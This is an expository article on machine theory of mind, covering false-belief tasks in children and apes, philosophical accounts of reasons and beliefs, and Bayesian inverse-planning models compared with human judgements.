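# Machine theory of mind: how artificial systems infer goals and beliefs, and whether they grasp that reasons explain behaviour

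## What theory of mind is and how machines have been given or taught it

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to agents and to use those states to predict and explain what the agents do. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to build or train computer systems that do the same. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions about what others will do. Premack later explained, as *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) reports, that they were asking whether the ape, like a human, attributes states of mind to another individual and uses them "to predict and explain" what that individual does. Explaining behaviour requires more than predicting it,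 because a prediction can be accurate without any account of why the behaviour occurs.

In their 1978 study, Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling; in another a box full of cement blocks stood in the way. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, handed Sarah two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks. Later tapes showed problems unlike those in the usual animal experiments, such as an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working. Sarah had to pick the right object in the right state, such as a lit paper wick rather than a burnt-out one, and she made one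 error in twelve choices. Premack and Woodruff thought she assumed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They admitted that in the first experiment she might instead have recognised a familiar sequence of events and chosen the picture that completed it.

### Beliefs, desires and reasons

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a person who walks to a fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. An onlooker concludes at once that the person is hungry. Everyday language has separate words for the mental states involved. A *desire* is wanting something to be so, and here the person wants to eat. A *belief* is taking something to be so, rightly or wrongly, and here the person thinks there is food in the fridge. The *goal* is the outcome the action aims at, which is getting food, and the *intention* is the person's commitment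 to a way of achieving it, by going to the kitchen and looking.

A *reason* is a belief and a desire that together make an action sensible to the agent and cause it. For example, a hungry person who believes the fridge holds food may open the door only because an alarm is beeping. The hunger and the belief would have made the action sensible, but they did not cause it, so they were not the reason for it.

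Beliefs and desires lead to action only in combination. A hungry person won't go to a fridge he believes is empty. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this point to criticise the chimpanzee study. He argued that nobody can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions without assuming something about its desires, or its desires without assuming something about its beliefs. If a person who wanted food closes the fridge empty-handed, this suggests he wrongly expected to find some, but it wouldn't if he had only wanted to see whether the light works. Bennett therefore rejected Premack and Woodruff's conjecture that an animal might work out others' motives before it could work out their knowledge.

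An observer can also predict what the person at the fridge will do with a *behaviour rule*, a learned link from observable circumstances to behaviour that mentions no mental state. For example, people who have just come home from work tend to open the fridge. Such rules can be very accurate.

### The false-belief tasks

None of Sarah's tapes depended on an actor being mistaken about anything. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains the problem, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out in 1978. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and somebody is looking for food. An observer (anyone who watches or reads about another agent and predicts its behaviour) can expect the person to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering the person's beliefs. The facts and the agent's view of them lead to the same prediction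 unless the agent is wrong. The *false-belief task* addresses this with a situation in which the right prediction depends on what an agent wrongly believes and not on what is true.

Wimmer and Perner published the first well-known version in 1983, a task of *unexpected transfer*. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) describe it in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, but three-year-olds typically choose the drawer.

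The version most people now know comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), in which the story is acted out with two dolls, Sally and Anne. The experimenter first checks that the child can tell the dolls apart. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who answers both control questions correctly has followed the story and remembers it, so a wrong answer about Sally must have another cause. The experimenter then repeats the story, but this time the marble ends up in his pocket.

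Of 27 typically developing children, with a mean age of about four and a half, 23 passed both trials. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. Every child answered the control questions correctly. The 16 autistic children who failed were not guessing, because they pointed to where the marble really was on both trials, including the second, when it was in the pocket.

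The other standard task is *unexpected contents*. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube, reveals a pencil, and asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in the tube. In a variant, the experimenter asks what the child herself thought was in the tube before it was opened. Most three-year-olds get this second question wrong and cannot report a belief they voiced moments earlier. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, tried to explain why. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, considered three possible explanations: that young children remember poorly, that they do not know what people normally expect of such a container, and that they misread the question. They hypothesised instead that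 three-year-olds lack a concept.

Wellman and colleagues pooled 77 reports covering 591 test conditions. When asked about someone else's belief, children of two and a half were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better than chance. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grew by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, so odds of 1 at 44 months become 2.94 at 56 months, or about 75 per cent correct. The transfer and contents tasks were equally hard. Children also did no better with their own past false beliefs than with other people's, which is a little surprising if one expects self-knowledge to be easier.

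Researchers still disagree about what failing the task means. Bloom and German argue that the task is hard for reasons unconnected with minds. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task that involves no beliefs, in which they must say what an old photograph shows after the scene has changed. Meanwhile, two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent was out of the room when somebody put it there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that three-year-olds can already distinguish a thought about a dog from a real dog. But Wellman and colleagues found that most changes that made the task easier, such as presenting the transfer as a trick on Maxi, helped children of all ages about equally,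 and children still went from wrong to right answers as they got older. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the younger children already understood false belief and failed only because of the test's other demands.

Bloom and German accept that passing the test is informative, and say it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee did so. This may not carry over to a machine, which may reach the right answer by a method no two-year-old has.

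### Theory and simulation

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people predict one another. On the theory account, people know some general principles that connect beliefs, desires and actions, and apply them to others much as they apply a rough physics to falling cups. On the simulation account, people need few such principles. They imagine themselves in the other person's situation and predict that the person will do what they would decide to do. Premack and Woodruff considered a form of simulation, which they called empathy. If Sarah simply chose what she would do in the actor's place, her choices should not depend on who the actor was. With Keith, her favourite trainer, she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight. With another man, for whom she had shown no affection, she chose it twice in eight and otherwise picked a failure or mishap, such as a fall over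 the box. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems, since Sarah may have been choosing what she would like to see happen rather than predicting anything. Premack and Woodruff raised a deeper difficulty in a footnote. To simulate a three-year-old, one must first know what a three-year-old knows, and simulation that depends on such knowledge is hard to distinguish from theory.

### Agents on a grid

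A program that reasons about agents needs a precise model of what an agent is. Most work on machine theory of mind takes this model from the mathematics of planning. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the possible states of a world, the actions open to an agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks the action with the highest expected total reward in each state.

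The usual example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves up, down, left or right. Mao and colleagues describe an eleven-by-eleven gridworld with walls and four coloured objects. The agent gains reward by reaching an object and loses a little with every step and every collision with a wall.

An agent in an MDP always knows the true state of the world, so it can never be mistaken about it. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation, such as the contents of the neighbouring squares, and plans using a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After every observation the agent revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. When nothing else in the world moves, the new probability of each possibility is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the observation would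 be if that possibility were true.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a one-row grid of eleven squares and sees only the squares next to it. A blue object, which carries the reward, lies at one end of the row. The agent gives the east end a probability of 0.8 and the west end 0.2. If it tries the east first and the object is there, it needs 5 steps. Otherwise, it sees the empty end after 4 steps, walks 4 back to the middle and 5 more to the west end, for a total of 13. The expected number of steps is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 13 = 6.6. Trying the west first would take an expected 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 13 = 11.4 steps, so the agent goes east.

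Suppose the object is actually in the west. An observer who sees the whole row and predicts from the facts will wrongly expect the agent to step west first, while one who predicts from the agent's belief will expect it to step east and turn back four squares later. This is a numerical version of Maxi's situation, in which the reward represents desire, the probabilities represent belief and the chosen route represents intention. However, Mao and colleagues point out that cognitive limits and lack of time constrain human rationality, and that the usual models do not properly account for either.

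### Three families of system

In one family of approaches, called *inverse planning*, researchers write the planner themselves and then run it in reverse. The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh which goals and beliefs would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the agent did. The designers build belief and desire into such a program from the start.

Observer networks start without a built-in theory of mind. In 2018, for example, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, a neural network that receives records of many simulated agents moving around a gridworld and learns to predict what they do next. If such a network represents beliefs at all, it learned to do so in training.

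Language models are the remaining family. Their basic training teaches them to predict the next word in very large collections of text, much of it by people describing and explaining one another. Nobody built a model of the agent into them. Researchers mostly test them with written stories like those about Maxi and Sally.

A correct answer from any of these systems leaves open whether the system grasps that agents act for reasons or only how they tend to behave. Bennett raised the same question about Sarah, who he thought might have reached her predictions "by purely behavioural computations". For example, the rule that agents return to where they last saw an object is enough to predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard and Sally to the basket, without any reference to their beliefs.

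## Theoretical arguments: telling a concept of reasons from a set of behaviour rules

### Reasons as causes

A behaviour rule can predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard, but it does not give his reason for going there. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason consists of a desire and a belief. The desire can be any favourable attitude towards a kind of action, including a sense of duty, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that the man performed one action that can be described in several ways. The man's reason explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler, so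 an observer who wants to explain an action has to know how the agent saw it.

Davidson mainly claimed that the reason causes the action. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many of his contemporaries denied that reasons could be causes. They thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Davidson answered that having a reason for what one does is not the same as acting for that reason, as in the fridge alarm case. A driver who knows that he ought to signal, for example, may raise his arm only to wave to somebody. Davidson argued that the "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" marks this difference, and that nobody had a better account of the word than a causal one. His article did much to make the causal view dominant.

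One objection was that causes require laws, while no strict law says what people with a given belief and desire will do. Davidson agreed that there is no such law. People usually have several competing reasons, and the one that later looks like *the* reason was only one of many they were considering. But we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. So an observer can explain an action he could not have predicted, and the reverse is also possible. Davidson also allowed that agents can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

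### Beliefs as predictive patterns

Daniel Dennett gives prediction a much larger role. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes an "intentional strategy" for predicting what something will do. One treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For Dennett, being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. A lectern does not qualify. Saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there adds no predictive power, because we already knew that it would stay put.

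Dennett argued that when we attribute beliefs to people, we pick out a real pattern in their behaviour, not one that exists only for the observer. He imagined Martians who can predict human movements from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts at once that a car carrying two people and a bottle will pull up outside. A Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every interaction on the road. If he never thinks of the people as agents, he misses the pattern, because many different sequences of movements would have led to the same arrival.

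Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, added that such a pattern need not match any structure in the brain. Evolution can shape a bird's wing to fit the principles of aerodynamics even though nothing in the bird represents those principles. He also imagined two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same woman, Ella. Their predictions sometimes disagree, but each observer predicts her well over the long run and treats his own errors as noise. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really hers.

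Dennett still allowed that beliefs have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best explanation is that more people in New York understand it and come to believe that lunch is free. His disagreement with Davidson is narrower than it first seems. Davidson holds that there is a fact about whether the driver raised his arm in order to signal, while Dennett holds that there may be no such fact if two interpretations of the driver predict his behaviour equally well.

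### The logical problem

Davidson and Dennett mainly asked what it takes to *have* beliefs and reasons. Psychologists who study chimpanzees have the further problem of telling whether an animal attributes them to others. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, gave a criterion that also suits machines. An animal with a theory of mind takes mental states to play a causal role in behaviour and does not identify them with behaviour or circumstances. A chimpanzee called Al may infer that Bert sees a predator from the fact that it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between them and the predator. But Al has a theory of mind only if Al treats seeing as distinct from having open eyes and a clear line of sight.

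Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the usual experiments cannot show whether an animal meets this criterion. In one experiment they criticised, Hare, Call and Tomasello placed a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room and hid food in one of two cups between them. The subordinate, which had a head start, often went for the food if it alone had watched the hiding, and did so less if the dominant had watched too. It may have understood that seeing leads to knowing, but it could also have used a rule such as "don't go after food that a dominant was facing when it was hidden". As a control, the experimenters let one dominant watch the hiding and then brought a different one to the door. Povinelli and Vonk replied that an intelligent chimpanzee need only remember which dominant had been present and facing the food.

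Their argument, which later writers named the "logical problem", starts from the premise that an observer cannot perceive mental states and has to infer them from something perceptible, such as the direction of another's face. A mind-reader must therefore already recognise the perceptible pattern and know what usually follows it. That knowledge is enough to predict the behaviour, whether or not the observer also attributes seeing or knowing to the other. Better controls don't solve the problem, because each one introduces another perceptible difference. The argument is general enough to apply to the false-belief tasks too.

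*Snipping or Editing?*, an essay on simplicity in this debate, quotes Povinelli and Vonk's account of what a behaviour-reader knows. A behaviour-reader stores specific behaviours and patterns abstracted from them, along with the statistical relations among these, and can compute from those relations what others are likely to do. Povinelli and Vonk were therefore not proposing that chimpanzees learn each response separately. Their account is also a fair description of a neural network that has learned to predict behaviour from a large set of records.

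The psychologist Andrew Whiten replied with an argument from simplicity. Suppose an animal can recognise four signs that a rival knows where some food is: the rival watched somebody hide it, found it earlier, heard it drop or followed another animal to it. Suppose also that knowing has three effects: the rival goes straight to the food, guards it and stops searching elsewhere. An animal that learns each connection separately needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. With one intervening variable, an internal state meaning roughly "he knows", it needs only 4 + 3 = 7, and a fifth sign adds one link instead of three. Call and Tomasello (2008) conceded that a behaviour rule can explain almost any single experiment, but argued that several kinds of experiment, each posing a new problem, now point to the same mental state.

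The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this argument. *Snipping or Editing?* points out that in his models the behaviour-reader has an intervening variable, just as the mind-reader does. Povinelli and Vonk said much the same. Everyone agrees that chimpanzees have internal representations, but they dispute what these represent. The count of links therefore favours having *some* summary variable, but that variable might mean "he had a clear line to the food" rather than "he knows".

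I think the reply is stronger when the signs are varied. If all of them are visual, a line of sight summarises them. Hearing the food drop and following another animal to it have little in common except that both leave the rival knowing where the food is. Povinelli and Vonk accepted that such data were conceivable, but thought behavioural patterns were enough to explain all the chimpanzee data they had.

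### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment to avoid the logical problem, and Povinelli and Vonk adapted it. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. With the red bucket over her head she is in darkness, but she can see through the blue one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket over their head, and can beg from either. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people wearing such buckets behave, because she has never seen anyone wear one. Povinelli and Vonk required that the cue be arbitrary, as the colour is here, and that the subject had never seen others act in connection with it.

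Researchers have run versions of this "goggles test" with several species, with mixed results:

- **Infants.** Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked the same but was transparent, as *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes. The infants then watched a puppet hide an object and remove it while an actor wore the blindfold. Those who knew the blindfold as opaque expected the actor to act on a false belief, and those who knew it as transparent did not.
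- **Apes.** Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, gave apes experience of a new barrier that was either opaque or see-through, and tracked their eyes as an actor behind such a barrier looked for an object. The apes used their own experience to anticipate where he would search. Penn and Povinelli had reported in 2007 that an earlier attempt with chimpanzees raised among humans failed.
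- **Dogs.** The result was negative, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* states.

The infant result is the less secure of the two positive results. Its test stage came from an earlier study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, which measured where infants looked in anticipation of an actor's reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* found that infants failed to anticipate the reach even when they did not have to consider anybody's belief, so the failure does not show whether infants attribute beliefs. It also does not undermine the ape results. Rothmaler, Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, used a blindfold to test whether another person's view influences people's responses even when it is irrelevant, and found no support for automatic belief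 tracking.

A behaviour rule might explain even a clear pass. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* raises the objection that a subject familiar with opaque barriers may have learned that individuals don't interact with things on the other side of them. Once it found that a barrier was opaque, it could apply this rule to anyone behind it. To address this, the study used two telescopes, both with transparent lenses, but one telescope made a particular object invisible. Henley and Povinelli likewise argue that an ape could track whether something geometrically blocks an actor from a banana without representing seeing. Povinelli now thinks that the current kind of experiment cannot solve the problem.

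The goggles test does not apply directly to a machine that has only watched or read about others, because the machine has no experience of seeing. Povinelli and Vonk's two conditions still apply. Researchers who control a network's training data can make sure that a cue is arbitrary and that the data never link it to an agent's behaviour, which is much harder to guarantee for a chimpanzee.

### Minimal theory of mind

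Davidson thought that being aware of a belief requires understanding that it may be false, whereas Dennett thought it enough to be systematically sensitive to another's beliefs in practical ways (see *awareness of belief*). In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly proposed a position between having a full concept of belief and having none. A minimal mind-reader represents a simpler state, *registration*, which connects an agent, an object and a place. Roughly, Maxi registers the chocolate in the cupboard if that is where he last encountered it. The mind-reader can predict Maxi's mistake by treating registration as a cause of action and expecting an agent with a goal involving an object to act as if the object were where he registers it.

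Unlike belief, registration leaves out how the agent thinks of the object. Suppose a child sees a neighbour leave the room by the door. The neighbour comes back dressed as Father Christmas and stands by the fireplace, and the child does not recognise him. If the child then looks for the neighbour, someone who attributes beliefs will expect the child to go to the door. A minimal mind-reader will expect the child to go to the fireplace, because it can represent the child's encounter with the neighbour there but not the child's failure to recognise him.

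Butterfill and Apperly proposed this account of how infants, chimpanzees, scrub jays and busy adults might track what others believe. It matters for machines because nearly all the classic false-belief tasks concern the location or contents of something, and a system could pass the location tasks by tracking registrations. That takes more than a rule about behaviour, but it doesn't require grasping what belief is.

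### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, apply this debate to current machines. They distinguish whether a system that observes an action and attributes a mental state gives the same answers as people from whether it uses the same computation to reach them. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and sees whether the animal touches its own head when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children.

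A program could answer multiplication problems from a table. If its makers add the right answer after each mistake, its scores will improve without it learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that developers may improve language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests in the same way. A model may also pass a test by relying on a general association. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there.

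The distinction explains some of the disagreement about language models. Researchers who credit the models with theory of mind mostly point to answers that match people's, while those who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the models compute their answers differently. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, but they warn that an altered story can be hard for other reasons. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and in the altered version the bag is transparent. A model that says the onlooker expects chocolate may have failed to reason about transparency rather than about minds. People also do worse on altered stories, though the models do worse still. Researchers should therefore measure human performance and include controls for these extra demands.

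Matching the human computation is probably too strict a test of whether a system grasps reasons. Hu and colleagues themselves note that psychologists disagree about what the human computation is, and a machine might represent beliefs and desires very differently from how we do. It matters more whether the machine's predictions depend on representations of beliefs and desires at all.

### Four tests of a concept of reasons

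These arguments suggest four tests, which together form a yardstick rather than a battery that the field has agreed on.

*Transfer* requires predictions to stay right when surface details change but the mental states do not. In one test from AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, a system learns from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. To pass, it must then expect an agent to go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round the barrier, so a system that has learned only that agents cross bridges fails.

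*Combination* requires a system to infer beliefs and desires separately and put them together in cases that were not in its training data. Suppose each simulated agent wants one of four objects and believes it is in one of three rooms, which makes twelve combinations. A network is trained on nine of these, which include every object and every room. It passes if it infers what a new agent wants from the agent's past choices and what the agent believes from what the agent has been able to see, and correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in the remaining three combinations. If it has memorised a route for each of the nine, it will fail on the other three.

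*Two-way use* requires a system to use the same model of an agent both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. If a system expects Maxi to go to the cupboard but sees him walk straight to the drawer, it should conclude that he has found out about the move or wants something other than the chocolate. It fails if it still reports that he wants the chocolate and thinks it is in the cupboard. A system could learn separate rules for each direction, so the evidence is stronger if new information about Maxi changes its predictions and inferences together. Muchovej and colleagues' experiment, described in a later section, concerns this kind of consistency.

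*Causal role* requires that the observer's prediction come from an internal state that represents the agent's belief or desire. The agent in the one-row grid, for example, wrongly believes that the blue object is in the east. Researchers find a state inside the observer that corresponds to this belief and change it to "west". The observer passes if it now predicts a step west but still reports the object's true position. If its prediction stays the same, the state was present but did not produce the prediction.

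No single test solves the logical problem. The state in the last example might represent the agent's last clear view of the object rather than a belief, so researchers would have to check whether it also changes when somebody *tells* the agent where the object is. The tests also don't fully capture Davidson's "because". Two-way use comes closest, if the agent has two possible reasons and his later behaviour shows which one he acted on. For example, if the hungry person who opened the fridge while its alarm was beeping silences the alarm and leaves without eating, he probably opened it because of the alarm.

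Defenders of Dennett's view would welcome the tests of transfer and two-way use, because these measure how widely the intentional strategy works for the observer. They would dispute the causal-role test most. For them, a system that predicts and interprets agents well in an open-ended range of situations has the concept of belief, and a failed search for a matching internal state may only show that researchers expected the wrong kind of structure. They would also question whether combination always has a right answer, since two different sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent equally well, as with Ella. But Dennett still thought the inside of a system mattered. A simple thermostat could control a tank's water level just as well as a room's temperature, so its states are hardly about heat. Giving it more ways to get information about the room and act on it requires a more complex internal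 organisation, and makes it harder to interpret its states as being about anything other than the room.

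## Models that invert a planner, compared with human judgements

Inverse planning takes a planner, a program that works out what an agent with a given belief and desire should do, and runs it in reverse to infer the belief and desire from the action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this with vision, which works back from an image to a scene, while computer graphics produces an image from a scene. Working backwards is harder in both cases because many scenes can produce the same image and many combinations of belief and desire can produce the same action.

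*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. But he may have been almost certain that it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known that the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. An observer has to weigh these explanations against each other.

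### Running the planner forwards and backwards

The planner takes a belief *b*, represented by probabilities as in a POMDP, and a desire *d*, which assigns a reward to each outcome. For each available action *a*, it computes a value, Q_d(b, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect, after subtracting a penalty for each step, if it takes *a* now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest value.

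Real agents sometimes make mistakes, so the models use a *softmax* rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β Q_d(b, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_d(b, a′))

The left side is the probability that an agent with belief *b* and desire *d* takes action *a*. The sum runs over every action *a′* open to the agent and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more often. Only differences between values matter, so the agent is less likely to take an action that is much worse than the best one than an action that is slightly worse.

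Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

P(b, d) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to each combination of belief and desire before the agent moved. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is a *joint posterior*, a new probability for each combination rather than separate conclusions about beliefs and desires.

When the agent takes several steps, the observer also has to follow how its beliefs change along the way. In the 2011 model the agent revises them by

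b₁(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) × b₀(y)

where *y* is a possible arrangement of the world, *x* is the agent's position, *o* is what it sees from there, and b₀ and b₁ are its degrees of belief before and after looking. The observer works out from the map what the agent can see at each point and performs this revision on the agent's behalf.

A small example shows how much depends on the agent's beliefs. Objects A and B are in two boxes, one a step to an agent's left and the other a step to its right. The agent is certain which box holds which object, and it goes left. Before it moves, the observer gives each object a probability of 0.5 of being the one the agent wants. Each step has a cost of 1, and β is 1. The agent expects to walk one step if it heads for the box where it thinks its object is, and three if it tries the other box first and has to turn back. The better direction is therefore 2 steps shorter,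 and the softmax rule gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, leaving 0.12 for the worse one.

| Agent wants | Agent thinks A is on the | Probability of going left | Posterior if beliefs are unknown | Posterior if observer is 95% sure agent thinks A is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.837 |
| A | right | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| B | left | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.113 |
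| B | right | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.044 |

If the observer knows nothing about the agent's beliefs, the two rows in which the agent wants A add up to 0.5, the same as before the agent moved. This illustrates Bennett's point about the chimpanzees, that an observer can infer nothing about a desire from an action without assuming something about belief. But the observer now gives a probability of 0.88 to the two rows in which the agent thinks the object it wants is on the left. If the observer later learns that the agent wants A, it can conclude with a probability of 0.88 that the agent thinks A is on the left.

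If the observer starts out 95 per cent sure that the agent thinks A is on the left, the probability that the agent wants A rises to about 0.84.

Suppose that somebody swapped the objects while the agent was away. The observer is 95 per cent sure that A is now on the right and attributes this belief to the agent too. It therefore wrongly concludes, with the same probability of 0.84, that the agent wants B. Three-year-olds who say that Maxi will look in the drawer also use their own knowledge in place of his, though their mistake is about what he will do rather than what he wants.

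### Goals in a maze

The 2009 study tested a simpler version in which agents know everything about their surroundings, so the model does not need to represent their beliefs separately. In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The experimenters told them the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

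Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three were planning models, which assumed respectively that the agent has a single fixed goal, that it can change its goal, and that it can have a subgoal on the way. The fourth was a simple heuristic that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The changing-goals model matched people best, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean that predictions and average ratings rise and fall exactly together). But the heuristic reached 0.96, ahead of the other two planning models. On most paths the agent walks straight towards its goal, so a high correlation in this experiment is weak evidence for a model by itself.

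The trials with a gap in the wall are more informative. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, with a wall in between that had a gap in it. When the agent walked all the way round the wall, its latest step was equally consistent with A and B. People nevertheless rated A nearly twice as likely, presumably because an agent that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The planning models reproduced this judgement, but the heuristic did not.

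In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the agent had at an earlier point. The changing-goals model scored 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91, while the models with a constant goal scored below 0.6.

The third experiment tested prediction. Twenty-three people saw up to four paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly made a detour through the same square, they expected it to do so again. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.96. The correlation was −0.03 for the fixed-goal model, which always predicts the shortest route, and reached 0.54 for the other two. The same planner thus served both to infer goals from actions and to predict actions from goals. However, no single assumption about goals fitted all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suspected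 that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has, but did not test this here.

### The food-truck study

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to agents who cannot see everything. In one scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the farther spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

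People conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A rule that people want what they move towards can't produce this answer, because the Mexican truck isn't on campus.

Baker and colleagues' model, Bayesian theory of mind, adds the student's *percept*, or what he sees, to the formulas above. It multiplies four probabilities: that of his percept given where he stands, that of his new belief given the percept and his earlier belief, that of his actions given his new belief and his desires, and the prior for the whole combination. The model represents his desires as a number for each truck, with a small penalty for each step he takes.

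In the first experiment, 16 people rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the hidden spot. The 73 scenarios analysed varied in the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw a path but not the food carts, and had to infer the carts' locations from what the agent must have seen. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. When he looked north, went west and then returned to the north cart, nearly everyone inferred that B was in the north, a closed A in the west and C in the east.

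Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. In TrueBelief, the agent always knows where the trucks are. In NoCost, walking carries no penalty. MotionHeuristic uses no mental states and predicts ratings from how the agent moves towards or away from each place, with weights fitted to people's answers.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts, inferred from what the agent saw |
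|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The table shows correlations with people's average ratings on scenarios that weren't used to fit the models. TrueBelief inevitably fails on beliefs, because it can't represent a belief that differs from the facts. Its worse performance on the student's desires is more informative, because one would expect it if people infer beliefs and desires together.

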